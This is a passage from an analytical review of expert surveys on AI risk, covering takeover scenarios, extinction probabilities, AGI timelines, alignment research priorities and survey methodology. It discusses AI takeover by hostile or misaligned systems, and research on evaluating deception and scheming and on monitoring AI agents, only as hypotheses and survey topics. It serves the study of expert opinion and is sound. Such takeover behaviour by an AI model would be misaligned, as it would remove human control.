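The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Individual answers varied much more than these medians. Almost everyone (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every named scenario got 70% or more from at least one person.

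Clarke and colleagues measured the disagreement as the average distance between each respondent's answer and the mean answer. For a takeover by a single hostile system, that distance was 13 percentage points. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. So they disagreed a good deal but did not form rival camps with fixed opinions. They were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

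The median respondent gave half of the probability to the three scenarios, combined, in which AI systems themselves take control. Someone who matched this median and the overall median of 10% would put the chance of such a takeover at 5%. The median in Bensinger's survey for a fairly similar danger was 30%. The comparison is rough, since it's possible that nobody in the 2020 survey held both median views, but it makes the gap between the surveys look even larger.

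Of the safety researchers surveyed, 69% also gave a lower probability to the oldest scenario, a takeover by a single hostile system, than when they entered the field. They may have decided that some other disaster would probably happen first, rather than that the scenario's premises were wrong.

A reader used these answers to estimate the relative value of research on cooperation and research on alignment. Clarke advised against this because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. For example, better cooperation between countries or companies could make both a war and a badly designed AI system less likely.

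### Estimates from 2026

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and most of the field's growth, so they are now mainly of historical interest. More recent answers come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small CEA event for leading people in AI safety and related fields. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026 and published the combined answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

These 59 people gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

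The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or engineered pandemic would count if its effects were bad enough. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

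Critics objected to presenting the attendees as the leaders of AI safety. One estimated that the kinds of people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had circulated essays arguing for some of the positions the survey then measured. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who take that risk seriously. The survey is a useful record of what well-connected people in this community believe, but a random sample of safety researchers might give quite different answers.

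The median answers in the three surveys were 10% in 2020, 30% in 2021 (for misbehaving systems) and 25% in 2026. These figures do not establish a trend, because the organisers chose different people and asked about different outcomes, causes and periods.

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that about 25% of takeovers would lead to literal human extinction and that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people then alive. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction. These are the views of two people, and other safety researchers would give very different numbers.

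### What alignment researchers think of their field

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that AE Studio's respondents generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that current agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well.

The respondents were less gloomy than this suggests. On a related question, they were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. The two answers are compatible, because a field can make significant progress and still not finish in time. AE Studio describes the researchers as hopeful, or at least not pessimistic, and the weaker description is probably safer.

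Respondents also rated research directions, which AE Studio took from a published review of the field and grouped into four broad kinds:

| Rank | Kind of research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding existing models | Evaluations, which test what a model can or tends to do, and interpretability, which studies how it works inside |
| 2 | Controlling AI | Removing deception, editing models, making their goals more robust |
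| 3 | Making AI solve the problem | Using AI systems to do alignment research |
| 4 | Theory | Provably safe designs, and corrigibility, which means designing a system to accept correction |

This order probably isn't unique to AE Studio's sample. The commenter from MATS, which trains safety researchers, reported that applicants and interested mentors for its summer 2024 programme had similar priorities. Both groups could still be following the same fashion, since trainees learn which topics matter from people already in the field.

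Alignment researchers predicted each other's ratings of research directions very well, unlike the effective altruists who misjudged their community's view of AI risk. The researchers were much worse at predicting each other's opinions about timelines. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Their answers about superintelligent AI followed a similar pattern.

People who disagree that AGI will arrive within five years may still think it quite likely. Someone who gives it a 30% chance could reasonably disagree with the statement and still prepare for AGI. The attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave dates, which are more informative. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the 48 people who also gave a year for a 25% chance had a median of 2030. Someone with both views would not expect AGI by 2030 but would still give it a one in four chance.

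The summit's organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, which includes a lot of manual work. Some attendees said they would give earlier dates for jobs done on a computer, by one to three years in one case. The definition may therefore make attendees seem to expect AI to master purely intellectual work later than they actually do.

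### A pause, and the link between safety and capabilities

More than 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed agreed that they currently supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. This fits their doubts about finishing alignment research in time. But the statement did not specify who would impose a pause, how long it would last or whether every country would take part. Someone who agreed with it might support a voluntary agreement between companies but oppose a government ban.

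AE Studio found some evidence that this could matter. It trained a statistical model to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral values, and the best predictor of support for a pause was how much they valued liberty. Berg and colleagues therefore suggested asking in future how alignment researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

Although respondents supported a slowdown, they generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". They also rejected the claim that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. They again misjudged their colleagues, whom they expected to see the two as incompatible.

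AE Studio suggests that alignment researchers see capabilities research as moving so fast that their own work could hardly speed it up. This is possible, but there are simpler explanations. Almost any useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so a rule against all such work would forbid most of the field, including the interpretability research that respondents like best. "Mutually exclusive" is also a very strong claim, and people can reject it while believing that many projects do more to advance capabilities than safety. Two respondents complained that these questions were unclear.

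These answers can be consistent with each other. An alignment researcher can support slowing the whole industry and still run a study that makes a model slightly more useful, because giving up the study wouldn't slow the industry by much.

### Which approaches are neglected?

AE Studio also asked respondents to write about what the field was neglecting. Many wanted more help from other disciplines, particularly cognitive psychology and behavioural science. Others mentioned neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. In a separate question, more than 55% of the sample agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, though few people offered a practical plan for achieving this.

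Another suggestion was research on the safety of brain-like AGI, meaning future systems that work on principles similar to those of the human brain. Respondents thought new researchers could contribute to it and that the potential benefits were high. Respondents also criticized their own field, describing the community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers, with no objective measures of progress and no good way of correcting its mistakes. Some worried that it rewards good communication more than research progress.

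AE Studio did not report how many people mentioned each subject, so it is unclear how common any of these opinions were. It used a language model to summarise the written answers, then picked out what it considered the main points, and called the result opinionated.

AE Studio argues that the field's doubts about its own progress strengthen the case for neglected approaches, which are promising directions that few people pursue. The survey data support this argument less strongly than AE Studio suggests, though the company's own work on such approaches is no reason to dismiss it.

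Wanting more variety is reasonable in a field whose members think it has missed plausible ideas. If all the popular approaches share a mistaken assumption, adding more people to each won't help, but a different approach might succeed. The MATS commenter also thought that funders set a high bar for speculative research into new approaches. If so, good ideas may go unfunded even when researchers want to work on them.

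However, AE Studio didn't ask respondents why they thought alignment was not on track, so funders can't use their answers to choose a remedy. If the existing ideas are good but too few people are working on them, for example, funders should expand the popular agendas. If the main problem is a lack of time, slowing AI development would do more good, and most respondents supported that.

The respondents' ratings also raise a problem for AE Studio's case for neglected approaches. The company says that the ones it favours would probably fall under theory, which the same researchers rated least promising. A small number of researchers working on an approach could mean that others have overlooked it, or that they have considered it and concluded that it won't work.

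AE Studio says researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these offer visible, measurable and prestigious results in the short term. It suspects that the field has settled on work that is better than the obvious alternatives but not good enough to solve alignment. The explanation is plausible, since scientists in every field like publishable results. But AE Studio did not test it, and there are other good reasons to favour evaluations. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous ability can help a company decide not to release a model, even if it doesn't help solve alignment.

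Funders need to know how much an extra researcher would achieve in each area. Suppose 100 people work on a popular approach with a 10% chance of success, and ten more would raise the chance to 10.5%. Suppose also that nobody works on a neglected approach, and ten people would give it a 1% chance. The neglected approach is then twice as good a use of the ten researchers, although it is far less likely to succeed. If they would give it only a 0.2% chance, the popular approach is better. Everything AE Studio's respondents said is consistent with both cases.

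AE Studio warns readers not to conclude that everyone should drop theory for interpretability, because the ratings only show what one unusual group of researchers currently thinks. The same warning applies to AE Studio's own conclusion. The survey gives a reason to look for new approaches and judge them individually, but little reason to think any particular one deserves funding.

### A newer expert ranking of safety research

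Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a later survey that came closer to asking what extra money would achieve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew about.

Each expert gave an area two scores from 1 to 5. The *importance* score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* score measured how strongly they agreed that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get each area's "promise", with a maximum of 25.

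The table shows the six highest-ranked areas and three others that are useful for comparison.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what abilities larger models will have | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
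| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

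The exact order means very little because so few people rated each area. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) responded, and they gave 546 assessments, or roughly five per area. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to analyze. Forecasting ranked first, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have ranked third, and if that person had chosen 3, it would have ranked sixth.

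The broader pattern is more convincing because it appears across many areas. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring dangers. Evaluation methods in general received 14 importance ratings, with one of the lowest levels of disagreement. An earlier survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI also found strong support for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Together with AE Studio's results, this is fairly good evidence that people who work on AI safety consider evaluations promising.

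This may be partly because researchers favoured their own areas. The survey's organisers mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas where they had expertise. Because the survey was anonymous, the organisers can't tell how much respondents favoured their own work. Specialists in evaluations would presumably rate evaluations highly, but specialists in other areas could favour theirs too.

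Theory came last in both rankings, but the term covered different work in each survey. The lowest-rated areas in the 2025 survey included the mathematics of how neural networks learn, such as why very large ones can perform well on data they have not seen. Most of this work is ordinary machine learning theory. AE Studio's category covered ideas that researchers developed specifically for alignment, such as provably safe designs and corrigibility. The low rating for machine learning theory is therefore weak evidence of how researchers would rate alignment theory.

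Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that came out of alignment research, is a better comparison. Experts rated its importance at 4.25, close to the scores of some leading areas, but its tractability at only 3.25. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training stronger AI systems with help from weaker ones, scored similarly, at 4.00 and 3.22. So the experts considered these long-standing alignment problems important but were less sure that $10 million and two years would make a visible difference.

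The definition of tractability favours work with quick results, which gives some support to AE Studio's suspicion that researchers prefer such work. It also puts several security projects at a disadvantage. Experts rated access control among the most important areas but thought a small investment would achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such problems need larger programmes lasting several years. A funder with $100 million to spend over a decade shouldn't simply follow the ranking.

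Nearly every respondent (52 of 53) rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. This is compatible with the doubts of AE Studio's alignment researchers, because a $10 million project can produce measurable advances without coming close to solving alignment, and the 2025 definition of severe harm included accidents that killed a few hundred people as well as existential catastrophes. The respondents may also have been a different kind of researcher from AE Studio's. About half of those who described their background worked or studied in universities, and 84% were specialists in machine learning or computer science.

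O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and governance, but the people surveyed before the 2026 summit could choose these as well as technical work. Each person was given 14 fields and picked up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States were among the most popular choices. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

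The question was about where to add resources, and technical research already receives more than most fields, so attendees who ranked it low may still have thought it useful. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted to spend less. Both groups could have been thinking about a fixed budget, where more money for one danger means less for another, or about a growing one.

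## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016. In the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform people at every task by 2042. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Yet in the 2023 survey, most respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

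AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 dates and percentages here come from a summary by Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, and may contain small errors. For example, Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), whereas the survey's organisers give 2060 in their paper.

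### Who answered in each wave

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | Somewhat above 15% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | 5% | 5% or more | 5% | 10% |

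The 2016 figure in the last row is for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The 2023 and 2024 figures are for extinction or disempowerment.

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses, then removed 472 (23%) from people it had invited by mistake. That is a high rate, and AI Impacts had earlier listed a similar one as a weakness of someone else's survey. But excluding people invited by mistake is much easier to defend than excluding people for their answers.

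The survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI. According to Portfolio, the organisers think so too, because these companies have published less and less at the venues used to compile the mailing list.

The survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The change in the sample is therefore unlikely to explain why the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

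### How the questionnaire works

AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find an address for. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It pays respondents (roughly $50 each for about 2,000 people) and sends reminders to those who don't reply. Before sending out the questionnaire, it asks test respondents to think aloud as they fill it in, to check whether people understand the questions as intended.

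No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. A computer randomly assigns most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts cover many topics without making the form very long. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question. Some critics had wrongly concluded from the small number of answers to certain questions that most people skipped them.

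Random assignment also lets the organisers test whether wording affects the results. They give different versions of a question to different random groups, so a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

Every question about timing has two versions. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, respondents say how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-years* version, they give the chance that it will be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each respondent gets one version for all the timing questions.

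The two versions should produce the same forecast, but the fixed-years version has produced later dates in every wave for which the organisers have reported the comparison. In 2023, this seemingly trivial difference in the question doubled the forecast wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years among people who named years to 34 years among people who named probabilities. Nobody answers both versions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent was inconsistent.

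### How many answers become one date

To combine the timing answers, the organisers first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average all the curves and report the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

The curves come from the gamma distribution, a family of distributions for quantities that cannot be negative, such as waiting times. A gamma distribution has one parameter for its shape and another, θ, for how far it stretches into the future. With a shape of 2, the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

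1 − (1 + *t*/θ) × e^(−*t*/θ).

Here is how the method would work with two respondents. Ana gets the fixed-probabilities version and says HLMI has a 10% chance within 3 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 23. Ben gets the fixed-years version and puts the chance at 3% within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 40% within 50. A shape of 2 fits both of them well, with θ = 6 for Ana and θ = 36 for Ben. Their curves give these probabilities:

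| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 85% | 11% | 48% |
| 25 | 92% | 15% | 54% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 40% | 70% |

The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 22 years. Ben never named a year for a 50% chance, but his curve reaches 50% after about 60 years, beyond the last date in his question. Averaging Ana's 10 years and Ben's 60 would instead give 35 years, a much later date.

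Averaging the curves also limits the influence of very late forecasts. If Ben's curve reached 50% after 600 years instead of 60, the pair's combined date would rise from 22 years to about 43, while the midpoint of their individual dates would rise from 35 years to 305.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgement calls. An analyst could, for example, use a different family of curves or take the median of the curves in each year. A headline date such as 2042 therefore depends partly on these choices. It also doesn't mean that half the respondents expect HLMI by then. In the example, Ana thinks HLMI will probably arrive within 22 years and Ben gives it only about a 13% chance, so the group's date matches neither forecast.

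Published charts of the combined forecast can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The 2023 chart has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 one because, as Grace and colleagues explain, the larger sample estimates the average more precisely. Individual forecasts remained very far apart.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is still too large to be chance. Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys' fixed-probabilities answers using a test that discards the most extreme values, and found p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for full automation of labour. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast.

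### Why HLMI and full automation are decades apart

HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labour covers every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both would be met once automation is feasible, even if employers have not replaced anyone.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are 56 years apart in the 2024 results. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

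Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they describe some differences between the questions. Only people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so others may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This probably explains only part of the gap, since respondents would have to think such disruption very likely to push their forecasts back by half a century or more.

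The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that will happen. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who only reads the phrase "every task".

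Neither date is clearly better. Thinking about real occupations could remind people of obstacles they would otherwise overlook, but starting with the hardest job could also make them too pessimistic about the rest. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because the calculation assumes steady progress, whereas 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

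Respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks in 2023, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. They gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. This contrast suggests that respondents changed their view of AI in general more than their view of any particular skill, although dates within a decade cannot move as far as one nearly 40 years away.

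Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier. Some of this may be an artefact, because AI Impacts kept all of the original tasks on the list whether or not AI could already do them. Respondents who didn't know that AI had recently succeeded at a task would give a future date for it.

In the first three waves, researchers who earned their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who earned theirs in North America.

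### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts asks researchers about the argument that AI could set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do nearly all research, including research on AI, and technological progress accelerates until it is more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

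In a related question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median probabilities that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions were 10% after two years and 60% after 30. The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60% figure was then 50%.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers some of these numbers absurd. He argues that an AI that can do everything better than a person, using a completely different design, would be more than slightly better. He therefore expects AI to be vastly better than humans as soon as HLMI arrives, and says the 10% chance after two years makes no sense.

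He is right about most tasks. Machines will reach human level at some tasks long before others, so by the time they master the last one, they will presumably be far ahead on the rest. But the question requires AI to be vastly better in *all* professions, and a machine that has only just overtaken the best surgeons would meet the definition of HLMI without being vastly better at surgery. A low probability after two years is therefore defensible, although 10% still seems low for people who think an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not.

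Mowshowitz also objects that respondents' probabilities for different developments by 2043 are inconsistent, since some of the developments imply others. This is a good reason not to treat the survey's answers as a single coherent forecast.

### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version of the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to Portfolio, the 2024 median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

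The median doubled, but opinion probably changed much less. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few people can move the median from one to the other. If 51 out of 100 people answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

The 2023 and 2024 results look similar. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of the question put the risk at 10% or more, which is barely enough to make the median 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the version of the question. The mean rose by about two percentage points, which is a better guide to the size of the change than the median.

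In 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or higher, considerably above the median.

The 2023 answers also show a framing effect. One of the three versions of the question had a median of 10%. It must have been one of the two narrower versions, which limit either the period or the cause, because the general version had a median of 5%. A catastrophe limited in either way cannot be more likely than a catastrophe of any kind, so the wording must have influenced people's answers.

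AI Impacts emphasises that every version of the question in 2023 had a median answer of at least 5%, as did the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. Anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance within 100 years must also think there is at least a 5% chance overall. The survey is therefore good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't think the danger is negligible, but poor evidence about whether their estimate is closer to 5% or 10%.

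### Optimism and alarm in the same people

AI Impacts also asks respondents to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. In the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, the median answers were:

- Extremely good: 20%
- On balance good: 25%
- Neutral: 20%
- On balance bad: 10%
- Extremely bad, such as human extinction: 5%

(They do not add up to 100% because each is the median for a separate outcome.)

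A researcher answering this question can expect HLMI to go well overall and still take the possibility of disaster seriously. For example, they might give 65% to the two good outcomes, 20% to the neutral one, 10% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad", meaning something like extinction.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

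Most respondents are very uncertain about the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that most AI researchers are optimistic or that most see a real risk of catastrophe, but either headline would mislead readers who assumed that researchers belong to one camp or the other.

### Safety research, the pace of progress and other worries

Support for AI safety research has grown. In 2016, 47% of respondents thought society should prioritise it more, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In the 2024 wave, 72% wanted more or much more of it. Total spending on safety research grew over those years, so the 2024 respondents were asking for an increase from a higher starting point.

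The researchers agree much less about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked them which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who preferred a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

These answers do not show how many researchers would support a law to slow AI down. A person might feel more hopeful if progress were slower but think that any attempt to enforce a slowdown would fail or give other countries an advantage. AE Studio asked alignment researchers a different question, which was whether they supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

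AI Impacts also gives respondents a list of harmful scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next 30 years. The shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern in 2024 were:

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
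| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Concern about misinformation was similarly high in 2023, at more than 80%, according to Gizmodo. AI Impacts reported that at least a third of respondents that year thought each of the eleven listed scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

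Far fewer machine learning researchers are concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the main subject of alignment research, than about deepfakes. This is consistent with a median extinction risk of 10%, because deepfakes already exist and will almost certainly cause some harm over 30 years, whereas a person who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how to weigh the likelihood of a harm against its severity. The question about concern covers only 30 years, so people who expect HLMI later than that may see little reason for concern about it within the period. Existential risk ranks much lower in surveys that ask researchers to name a single main worry.

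### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Non-response bias is the most common objection to ESPAI. An EA Forum reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have given different answers if they had. The comment was about a 15% response rate, which has since fallen to 10%.

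AI Impacts replies that most people don't know the survey covers extinction when they decide whether to take it. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages before they have to answer something, and only the third mentions extinction. Half of respondents answer questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction.

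In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. AI Impacts considered the worst case, in which everyone who left or skipped the extinction questions was less worried than those who answered them. The true medians would then be at about the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the recorded answers, which were both still 5%.

However, invited researchers may recognise the organisers' names and know of their links to the AI safety community. AI Impacts found that invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates. It also argues that researchers educated in the United States should be more likely to recognise the organisers than those educated in Europe or Asia, yet all three groups had median risk estimates of at least 5%. This evidence is only indirect, since every group could include people who recognised the organisers and declined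 to take part.

AI Impacts' most persuasive check for selection bias looks at how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they can hardly have taken part because of a strong fear of AI. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Enthusiastic participation by safety researchers therefore does not explain the 2023 result.

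The check is less useful against the opposite problem, in which sceptics don't take the survey because they think the subject is silly. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. Based on a tiny informal poll, such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this is too high.

If researchers who put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more were twice as likely as others to take part in the 2024 survey, 34 of every 100 researchers could supply 68 answers for every 66 from the rest, which gives the published result of 51%. So even with a very strong bias, about a third of researchers would still hold this view. If the worried researchers were three times as likely to take part, the true share would be about 26%.

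AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many of the people who didn't respond in 2023. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited, so their lower response rate had little effect on the results. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming.

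These checks are much more thorough than those in most surveys of AI researchers. But they cover the 2023 wave, and the response rate was a third lower in 2024. The results of the checks make a large bias in 2024 less likely but cannot rule it out.

A poll at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University shows how ESPAI differs from a survey with strong self-selection. Before the event began, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general ESPAI question. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the ESPAI mean. The altered wording, a choice of ranges instead of free numbers, and a gap of more than two years between the surveys may all have contributed, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are plainly not typical of AI researchers.

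Self-selection could also distort the forecasts of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who doubt that machines will ever match humans have less reason to become AI researchers. A perfect response rate would not solve this, because those people would not be invited to take the survey.

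### Funders, framing and forecasting skill

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shapes the survey to please funders who worry about AI. AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to distort its results. It adds that much of the survey's funding goes to the respondents, and that it would make little sense to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if it wanted biased results.

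This answers the charge of dishonesty fairly well, but organisers can influence a survey without meaning to. People who worry about extinction are more likely to include several questions about it, which may lead respondents to take the idea more seriously. AI Impacts' best protection against this is its openness. It reports how answers vary with the wording, keeps its questions almost identical from wave to wave, and has released a reanalysis of the 2023 data with the code. Because the questions barely change, any constant effect they have on the answers should be similar in every wave, so the trends across waves are more trustworthy than the results of any single wave.

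The framing effects limit what anyone can conclude about timing. In 2023, asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the forecast wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled it, from 24 years to 93. The same survey produced dates of 2042 and 2098, which would lead a government to act very differently. The safer conclusions are that researchers give HLMI a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades, and that their forecasts moved earlier after 2022 under every wording.

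Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI researchers may be unused to assigning probabilities and have no special knowledge of the politics or economics that will also affect the outcome. AI Impacts says the forecasts are probably not very reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates.

It gives two reasons for collecting the forecasts anyway. One is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true. The survey refutes this claim by showing what researchers sincerely believe, even if their forecasts are inaccurate.

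The other reason is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether they regulate AI or leave it alone. AI Impacts argues that without a trustworthy model, guesses from many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a good argument for consulting researchers but a weaker one for relying on them alone, since people with a record of accurate forecasting can also make estimates.

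## Other evidence on machine learning researchers' views

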